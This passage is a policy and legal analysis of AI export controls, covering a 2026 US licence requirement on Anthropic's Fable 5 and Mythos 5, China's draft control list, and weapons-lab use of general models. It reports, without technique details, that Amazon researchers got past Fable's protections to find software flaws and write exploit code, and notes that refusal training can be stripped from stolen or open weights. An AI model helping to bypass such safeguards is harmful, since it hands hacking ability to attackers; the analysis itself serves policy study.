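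The rating can change even if the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A bypass that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been severe. The same behaviour would rate 0 today because every security scanner now detects it.

A regulator could tie its response to these levels, for example by requiring only a repair for a minor bypass and reserving suspension for a critical one. The scale would need changes to suit CBRN weapons. A bypass that works for only one kind of cyberattack limits what an attacker can do, but someone who wants to make a nerve agent may need only one procedure. The draft lets reviewers raise the level for a single very dangerous answer, and for these weapons they would probably need to do so routinely. Someone other than the developer should also confirm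 the score, since the developer has an interest in a low one.

### Public and stolen weights

Once someone else has a model's weights, refusal training is the only one of these technical protections left, and they can remove it with further training. A developer that publishes its weights can still run a well-protected online service, but anyone who wants to avoid the protections can download the model.

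Theft is a realistic danger even for a company that keeps its weights private. Anthropic admits that a highly sophisticated state "could have a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritizing this.

A weapons rule could therefore treat the service and the weights separately. It could regulate the public service more lightly, for example by not requiring individual users to have a licence, as long as the service kept passing independent tests. The rule would still cover the weights regardless of safeguards, and anyone who held them would have to meet a security standard. The restricted-access version would have to meet the same standard, but its developer could rely more on account checks and less on classifiers. These measures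 would not work for weights that are already public, so before a developer publishes an open model, regulators should examine its abilities with its refusal training removed.

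## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For 18 days in June 2026, Anthropic needed an American export licence to let any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the restricted-access version of the same model. The Commerce Department imposed the requirement after Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's protections, which were unusually strong for a public assistant. No court ruled on whether the department had the power to impose it, and officials have since cited the case as a warning to other AI companies.

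### The executive order of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding software flaws to release to the public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Criminals and foreign governments use such flaws to break into computers. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

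The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, would decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order sets no compute threshold. It does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or the strength of a model's protections.

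The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask whether a model it was building was covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government would choose together. A rejected draft from May had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

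Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, but Anthropic needed a licence ten days after the president signed the order.

### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released both versions on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the agencies' deadline. Fable went to the public, while Mythos, which had fewer protections, went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The company had tested Fable's protections with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release.

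On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to raise concerns that users could bypass the protections. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find several software flaws, something the protections should have stopped it from doing, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

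Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a company source who said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

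Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script to see when Fable would stop working and lost access at 9:59 p.m.

The shutdown affected many people who had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI was now as essential as electricity and that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Stopping a shipment of missile parts mostly affects one buyer, but a licence requirement for a general-purpose assistant can disrupt a hospital because of an unrelated problem with hacking.

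### Why the government acted

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic responded when officials raised it. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the administration's account, which White House adviser David Sacks gave on 13 June. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails between Fable and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused.

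Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, since the company had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

Other officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. The charge is weak because the order made cooperation voluntary and the agencies had not finished the framework.

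Concern about China also played a part. About two weeks earlier, the White House had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given a foreign organisation access to an earlier Mythos model. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The source close to Anthropic described it as a global telecommunications company and said Anthropic had cut off its access without any such threat. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) then reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. It was unclear what evidence the government had for this, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter in their talks about the bypass.

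Lutnick's letter gave a more general reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler referred questions about this evaluation to the department's AI testing office, CAISI. Kessler also said that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications normally get, and that it did not need to.

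Anthropic argued that the bypass had not given anyone a new ability. It tried the tasks in the Amazon report on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. At least eight models could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

Much of the public detail about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it was minor. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* concludes that the abilities described in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge.

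The tests on weaker models are good evidence that this bypass did little harm, but much weaker evidence that Fable's protections were adequate, because someone who finds one bypass may later find another that unlocks Mythos's abilities. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced officials that such bypasses were coming soon. This fear was reasonable because Britain's testers had already got further than Amazon, although not reliably.

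The same fear applies to every highly capable model. Anthropic replied that all known safeguards have some weaknesses, and that recalling a model over a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Neither the government nor the industry had a published standard for how weak a model's safeguards must be before it has to come off the market.

### The return of the two versions

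The Commerce Department eased the controls on Mythos first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos to the organisations on an attached list, which were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Fable remained under the controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

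The government released the version with fewer protections four days before the one with more. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model. The department could check a list of power companies and banks but not Fable's users, so it had to rely on Fable's protections.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both versions, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter's statement that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic's main technical change was the new classifier that blocks nearly all uses of the Amazon technique. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant bypasses quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

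Users bore some of the burden of this settlement. *Fable's return and fallout* reports complaints that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick's "is informed" letter relied on two provisions. One of them, Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

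The other provision, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), is a catch-all control. BIS can use it to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, or support such a service's work.

The law firm Mayer Brown examined these grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use the models, but it found three aspects of the letter unprecedented.

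In the EAR, technology is always information required for some other item, but Lutnick's letter treated Fable and Mythos as technology without naming an item they were required for. Even the 2025 rule on model weights did not cover models as such. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and does not refer to AI.

People who use Fable receive answers to their questions, but never the weights or source code. BIS said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have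 this power.

Under the deemed export rule, a company needs a licence for foreigners inside the United States only if it "releases" controlled technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases the model. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely being able to access technology is not one either. This reasoning does not cover a foreign Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself.

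The government's best reply is probably that a rival could use access for distillation, asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Access could then give the rival much of what it would gain from the weights. The essay responds with a comparison to software, where programmers write source code and computers run a translated version called object code. Experts can recover source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code. It is hard to see why distillation should make access count as a release if the possibility of recovering source code does not do the same for object code.

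The comparison is weaker if distillation is much easier than reverse-engineering object code. But even then, the government would only need to control mass querying, which a provider can detect and limit, and not ordinary uses that don't copy the model, such as asking Fable for help with a spreadsheet.

The June letter does not fit the theory that each answer a model gives is controlled technology, because it named two models rather than any kind of answer and applied before users had asked their questions. That theory would avoid the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer.

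Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter applied to foreigners from every country, so a Canadian programmer needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. A spy can easily open an account in Canada, and the department could use this to justify the wider requirement. But the same argument applies to most things sold online, and accepting it would extend section 744.22 to every country.

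Anthropic might also have had a defence under the EAR's exemption for published software. It would have been stronger for Fable, which the company offered to the public, than for Mythos. To show that Fable had been exported, the government would have had to argue that using it counts as receiving the software. But on that reading, Anthropic had already given the software to a vast number of people, which looks rather like publication.

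A more orderly option, which Mayer Brown suggests, is for BIS to add a temporary entry to its control list, with technical limits that apply to every developer. Companies would then know which abilities worried the government before they released a model. BIS would still have to settle whether access to a model counts as an export.

### The lawsuit

On 23 June, Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside. Legion, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, was building Fable into its products and employed developers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company accused the department of exceeding its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covered access to an AI model hosted in the cloud, according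 to TechRadar's *Way out of line*.

Legion dropped the case after foreign users regained access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of its lawyers said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question. It might have sided with the government, since American judges are often reluctant to second-guess national security decisions. Another company that receives such a letter will face the same uncertainty and may be unable to wait months for a ruling.

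Members of Congress were also uneasy. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, called the controls a "significant new application" of export powers. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

### OpenAI's limited release and the August framework

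OpenAI's next release suggested that the controls might influence other developers. The company announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it offered the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to release the model to everyone and called the change "bad news". The company described the arrangement as a short-term step, and the administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

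The framework that the June order required was ready by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was going to exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

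Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing a detailed hacking test would show foreign developers what to aim for and let companies train their models to do badly on it. But developers need to know roughly what brings a model under review. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that governments previously published the key length at which an encryption product needed a licence, while keeping their methods for assessing products classified. De Mooy suggests that officials could likewise name the kinds of automated hacking that lead to a review without releasing the test.

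De Mooy also asks how long a review can last. The order allows the government up to 30 days, but does not specify when the period starts or what happens if officials want more time. De Mooy proposes a maximum, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Developers would get written reasons for a decision and a way to appeal. The government would also publish how it chooses the organisations that get early access, which numbered about 100 in August.

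### The dispute over de facto licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote the October article, had argued in August that the United States already had a licensing system in all but name. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he accepts that no single step created this system. But he argues that the government forced one company to withdraw its models, persuaded another to delay a release, and then wrote secret rules for future models, which together let it decide who gets a powerful model and when.

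Lutnick's announcement that the controls were ending supports this reading. He wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is what a licensing office does before a release.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries that a secret system invites favouritism. A president could give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold up a company's model while a competitor's goes on sale. The article gives no evidence that either has happened, but it cites the administration's other dispute with Anthropic, over military use of its models, as a reason for distrust. Sacks has denied that the two disputes are connected. Conner wants Congress to let the government restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

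The administration's legal answer is fairly strong. The clause on licensing only prevents officials from using that part of the June order to create a licence requirement. Another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and Lutnick relied on export law. The administration also says it prefers cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

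Officials have been less reassuring about what happens to companies that do not cooperate. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if its developer did not follow the order's process.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was blunter in an October interview described by Stan (2026) in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*. Michael is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force that had just held its first full meeting. He agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI labs in line and cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent. He said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its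 model.

A company can still legally decline to join the framework, but it now risks having officials shut down its product the same afternoon, on legal grounds that no court has tested. Few companies with hundreds of millions of users would take that risk, so the critics seem right about the practical effect even if the administration is right about the wording of the order.

The encryption precedent also supports the critics. Those controls had published limits that applied to every exporter, whereas the June letter applied to one company and gave no limits. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, made a complaint similar to the one from Congress. He thought the Biden administration's AI rules were "flawed and overly complex" but at least predictable.

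### Capability and protections together

The administration never published the test it applied in June, but its decisions suggest that capability determined which models officials worried about, and the strength of the protections determined whether the public could use them. An official said that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release. Fable was available until officials stopped trusting its protections, and it returned with a better classifier. A list of approved users replaced some of the protections for Mythos.

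This approach is quite different from the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which base a developer's duties mainly on training compute, however good its safeguards are. It comes closer to measuring actual danger, because a model that can attack a power grid is less of a threat if hardly anyone can get it to do so, and a compute threshold cannot reflect that.

It is also much harder to predict. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance but cannot know when an outsider will find a bypass or how the government will rate it. Developers might respond by testing their protections more thoroughly, but they might also share less. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. That would be a serious loss, because some of the best information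 about weak protections comes from the companies themselves.

The June order's test also has little relevance to most weapons work because it measures hacking ability. A purpose-built model that designs missiles would not count as a covered frontier model, though it would usually need an export licence anyway. A protein model such as ESM3 would fall outside the order too. However, the legal grounds in Lutnick's letter are wider than the order. If remote access does count as an export, BIS could send a similar letter to a company that offers a powerful biology model online, provided BIS could point to a risk from foreign military intelligence or call the model an essential emerging technology.

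Open-weight models fit the test worst because their users can remove the protections. A capable open model should therefore worry officials more than Fable did, yet the August framework was expected to exempt the cheaper ones. A practical reason for the exemption is that small developers could struggle with a government review. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than those on physical goods. The June letter had no effect on Kimi K2.7, which could do everything that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do.

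## China's October 2026 draft list of controlled AI technology

American export controls cannot restrict Chinese models such as Kimi K2.7, but the Chinese government is drafting its own. Its October 2026 draft treats the two kinds of AI system separately. It would ban the export of high-performance AI agents used mainly for defence and other sensitive government work. Companies could export the largest general-purpose models with a licence, and foreigners could keep using them online without one.

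China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry issued the draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The prohibited part of the catalogue bans exports outright, as CSET explains, while the much longer restricted part allows them under conditions. China has two separate lists for dual-use items.

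The public could comment until 15 November 2026, and the announcement set no date for a final list. It is unclear whether the ministries have issued one since. They opened the previous revision for comment on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and finished it that July. Issuing a final list before the end of 2026 would be faster than that.

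### Agents for defence work

The detailed entries are in an annex, and Rong (荣, 2026) describes them in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* for the Chinese magazine South Wind Window. The ban covers agents that reach a set level of performance and are used specifically or mainly in defence and the arms industry, critical information infrastructure, core government work or similarly sensitive settings. A simple program that orders spare parts for an army depot would probably escape the ban, as would a very capable one that mostly handles insurance claims.

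The Chinese draft's word "mainly" sets a wider test than "exclusively", the word used in the European Union's AI Act. The Chinese test also seems to depend on how people use an agent, unlike the "specially designed" test in Western export law. An agent that a software company built for factories could therefore come under the ban once an arms maker became its main user.

An agent can reach the required performance through any one of three abilities:

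| Ability | Level in the draft |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a job into at least 20 steps with 80 percent accuracy, and completes 90 percent of them |
| Working together | At least 60 agents work at once, with 85 percent consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent needs |
| Using tools | Works with at least 200 outside tools, picks the right one 90 percent of the time, and combines three or more with 90 percent success |

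An agent also qualifies if it can either plan 20 steps deep or run ten agents at once, and can also control at least ten units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds and beat 90 percent of humans at standard games. Rong sees this as the military part of the entry, but it could also affect game companies. Tencent and NetEase have programs that outplay nearly all professionals at games such as StarCraft II, and commanding a dozen soldiers on a screen is fairly similar to commanding a dozen drones. Rong expects that the companies will still be able to sell their games abroad, but not the decision-making engines behind them.

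If an agent reaches one of these levels but has mainly civil uses, the draft restricts its export instead of banning it.

An agent's success rate depends on the tasks in the test, so the figures are less precise than they look. The same agent might complete 95 percent of its steps when booking flights and 60 percent when repairing software. Unless the final list names the tests, a company could choose difficult ones to avoid the controls.

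### Hacking tools and protected data

Two other entries cover cyber tools by what they do. The draft bans the export of technology for AI that writes malicious code and keeps changing it, and restricts the export of technology for AI-assisted searches for software flaws. Treating flaw-finding more mildly makes sense because defenders need it too. American officials were worried about the same ability in Claude Mythos.

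The draft also bans exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restricts exports of those trained on "important data", a less sensitive class of protected information. This could cover a language model that a contractor retrained on secret government records, even if the model was too small to meet any other test. A foreign buyer might be able to extract some of those records from the model, so a rule based on data seems more useful in this case than one based on size.

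### Size and rank

The draft list also restricts other large models if they were trained with at least 10^26 calculations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable models in the world. American law uses the same figure for training calculations.

The parameter test covers some models that the compute test would miss, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

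6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 calculations

That is only 9 percent of the compute threshold, but the model would need a licence because of its size.

Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters. Rong adds ERNIE 5.0 to these two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the limit, but Rong places it in the global top ten.

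Unlike fixed numbers, a test based on rank keeps up with progress without amendment. But a developer cannot know before training where its model will rank, and the rank may depend on whose ranking officials use. The eleventh-best model would be exempt, even though it could probably help someone make a nerve agent if the tenth-best could. A model would also drop out of the controls as soon as ten better ones appeared, even though its abilities had not changed.

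### Using a model and holding a copy

The Securities Times' (证券时报) *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术* reproduces the ministry's answers about how the controls would work. They would apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Someone in Brazil who uses a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model) receives only the model's answers, so the ministry does not count this as exporting the model. The American government took the opposite position in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

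Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count as an export. The ministry would allow an automatic licence when a company uses its own cloud overseas, where the weights leave China but stay under the company's control.

This distinction is much easier to apply than a rule based on users' nationality, because a company knows when it hands over a copy of a model. But it only protects the technology and doesn't prevent misuse. A foreign terrorist could ask a Chinese chatbot about nerve agents without anything being exported, so any protection would have to come from the chatbot's safeguards or other laws.

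The ministry also leaves out lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. That exemption is sensible for a phone assistant, but small models can be useful to armies too, as in Ukraine. The ministry's answer about online access refers to restricted models, so it does not settle whether a foreign army could use a banned defence agent through an API.

### Published models

The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Rong concludes that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max would face no real restriction. The exemption would not apply to ERNIE 5.0, which is a closed model. A company that keeps its weights private may therefore face stricter rules than one that releases them, as in American export law.

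The ministry plans to treat open-source releases of controlled AI technology differently, with automatic licences issued almost as soon as a company files. Developers would then have to notify officials before a release. The ministry would be unlikely to stop many releases, but it would have a procedure to use if it later wanted to be stricter.

### The duty to register

Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, even though the list is only a draft. The duty began on 16 October and lasts until the final version takes effect. It applies when a company sells ownership of a technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It also covers exports already under way. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and then give the ministry details of the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price.

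The trade lawyer Ting Peng says this goes beyond ordinary technology transfers and could affect investments and company takeovers, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). For weapons, the most useful detail is probably the intended use, since it could alert officials to a military customer. However, a buyer can lie to the exporter about it.

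Registration does not seem to have slowed the leading companies much. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it by 22 October for both open model releases and overseas licensing. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) notes that an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual".

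### The four kinds of system

The draft is strictest on some, but not all, purpose-built weapons tools. A high-performance agent that plans military operations would fall under the ban. A Chinese counterpart of Luminary's submarine model probably would not, because it predicts how a hull will perform and does not plan or carry out tasks. China's dual-use lists or arms export rules would have to cover such a model.

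Civil specialist models are mostly too small to meet the thresholds, but the biomedicine entries come closer to covering them. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports a proposed ban on exporting technology for genetically modifying pathogens, or for strengthening their traits by growing them through repeated generations. A protein model that suggests changes to a virus might count as part of one of these laboratory techniques, but its developer could argue that the model only makes predictions. Many university models would be exempt anyway because their developers have published them.

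A general-purpose assistant needs a licence only if its model meets one of the tests and a copy goes abroad. The model's protections don't affect the company's duties or, under the conditions published so far, its chances of an automatic licence. A Chinese company could therefore lift some protections for approved foreign users and serve them online without a licence. It would need a licence to put the model on those users' own servers, just as it would for the public version.

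Such a product may exist soon. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the hacking abilities of Mythos have led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. The entry on finding software flaws might then restrict the technology behind a Chinese version, whatever the model's size or rank.

### Security and industrial policy

The ministry justifies the AI entries mainly on security grounds. It warns that tools for generating malicious code could help people attack infrastructure, defence systems and government networks, and that terrorists or other non-state groups might obtain them. It says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country, and it expects most AI technology to remain free to export.

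Security explains only part of the list well. The ministry points out that solar technology has uses in spacecraft and drones, but one solar entry covers production lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes of polysilicon a year. That entry seems to protect a commercial advantage more than a military secret. CSET interpreted China's addition of battery technologies in 2025 as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them.

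Supporters of the draft also give economic reasons. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, said the catalogue protects the country's economic and technological interests and keeps others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). In the summer, regulators had asked Chinese AI companies how to stop Western buyers from acquiring the country's technology and leading start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

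The start-up Manus seems to have been especially important. It makes a popular AI agent, which is a general office assistant rather than a weapons tool. Manus developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Rong credits the case with pushing China towards formal AI export controls, and the registration duty now covers this kind of foreign takeover.

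The Chinese government considered stricter controls in July, when officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). By October they had decided to leave online access open, which lets Chinese companies keep their foreign customers.

The two aims overlap for the newest models, because a foreign buyer could use one to compete with Chinese companies or to strengthen an army. They diverge as a technology ages. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. This makes sense for preserving a commercial lead, but an old model that can help someone make a pathogen is still dangerous after better models appear. Removing it would make sense for security only if the same help had become easy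 to get elsewhere.

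## General-purpose models in government weapons work

China's draft sets controls on an AI agent based partly on whether people use it mainly for defence work. In the United States, nuclear-weapons laboratories and the Pentagon already use models from companies that also serve the public. Officials and developers have described where these models run and who uses them, but have said little about whether anyone retrained them or changed them to refuse fewer requests.

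### The nuclear-weapons laboratories

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install a reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that company representatives arrived that May with armed guards, carrying the weights of o3 in locked metal briefcases. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet. Scientists there and at the other two main weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, use o3 from their desks much as other people use ChatGPT.

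Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says it later moved Venado to a classified network for national security research, including studies of how plutonium ages. Vox reports that the model now has access to some of the country's most sensitive data on nuclear weapons. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before 1992, and officials hope AI can use the results to improve the weapons as well as maintain them. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, gave as examples an explosive that would not react if dropped and parts that would be cheaper to manufacture.

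OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) had described the laboratories' nuclear programme in milder terms, as an effort to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure weapons and materials. The company promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances. Making warhead parts cheaper fits that description only loosely, and outsiders cannot tell whether the review covered such work.

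The clearest changes are to o3's surroundings, which now include a closed network, secret data and users with security clearances. Vox calls the test records "training data", which might mean that the laboratory trained o3 further on them or that it used them to train separate models. Public accounts do not mention lifting o3's refusals, although a model that refused every question about warheads would be of little use at Los Alamos.

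In August 2026, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* called for "frontier-class AI models" built with the laboratory's weapons-test data, and for faster weapons design, experiments and production. A model trained on that data to design warheads would be a purpose-built weapons tool, even if its developers started from a public model.

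Livermore chose a more ordinary product, Claude for Enterprise, which is Anthropic's version for large organisations. Anthropic announced in July 2025 that about 10,000 of the laboratory's staff would get it. The announcement lists nuclear deterrence among the areas of research Claude would support, along with fusion energy and emergency response. Its security features, such as audit logs and encryption, control who uses the model but do not change what it can do. In March 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) noted that President Trump's order for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology could affect the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory. It is unclear whether Livermore still has Claude.

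The laboratories' use of AI is likely to grow. In November 2025 the White House launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up research with AI. Seven of the programme's first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Some are defensive, such as tracing radioactive material after an attack, but another aims to speed up the handover from nuclear weapons designers to producers. By December 2026 the department was deploying AI agents across its laboratories, according to Dille (2026), *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*.

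### Connecting a model to a simulator

Two published projects from the weapons laboratories show how researchers can turn a general-purpose model into a design tool without retraining it. Both concern fusion experiments rather than weapons.

*URSA* (Grosskopf, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of agents that Los Alamos built on OpenAI's models. The researchers wrote instructions for each agent and provided tools, including web search and a program that simulates lasers compressing a fuel capsule. They asked the system to find a capsule design that released as many neutrons as possible. It found nearly optimal designs in fewer than ten simulations, while the best run of a standard optimisation method needed 47 to do as well. The researchers suspect that the models' existing knowledge of fusion helped. The researchers ran the comparison only a few times, with a simplified simulation,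 so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

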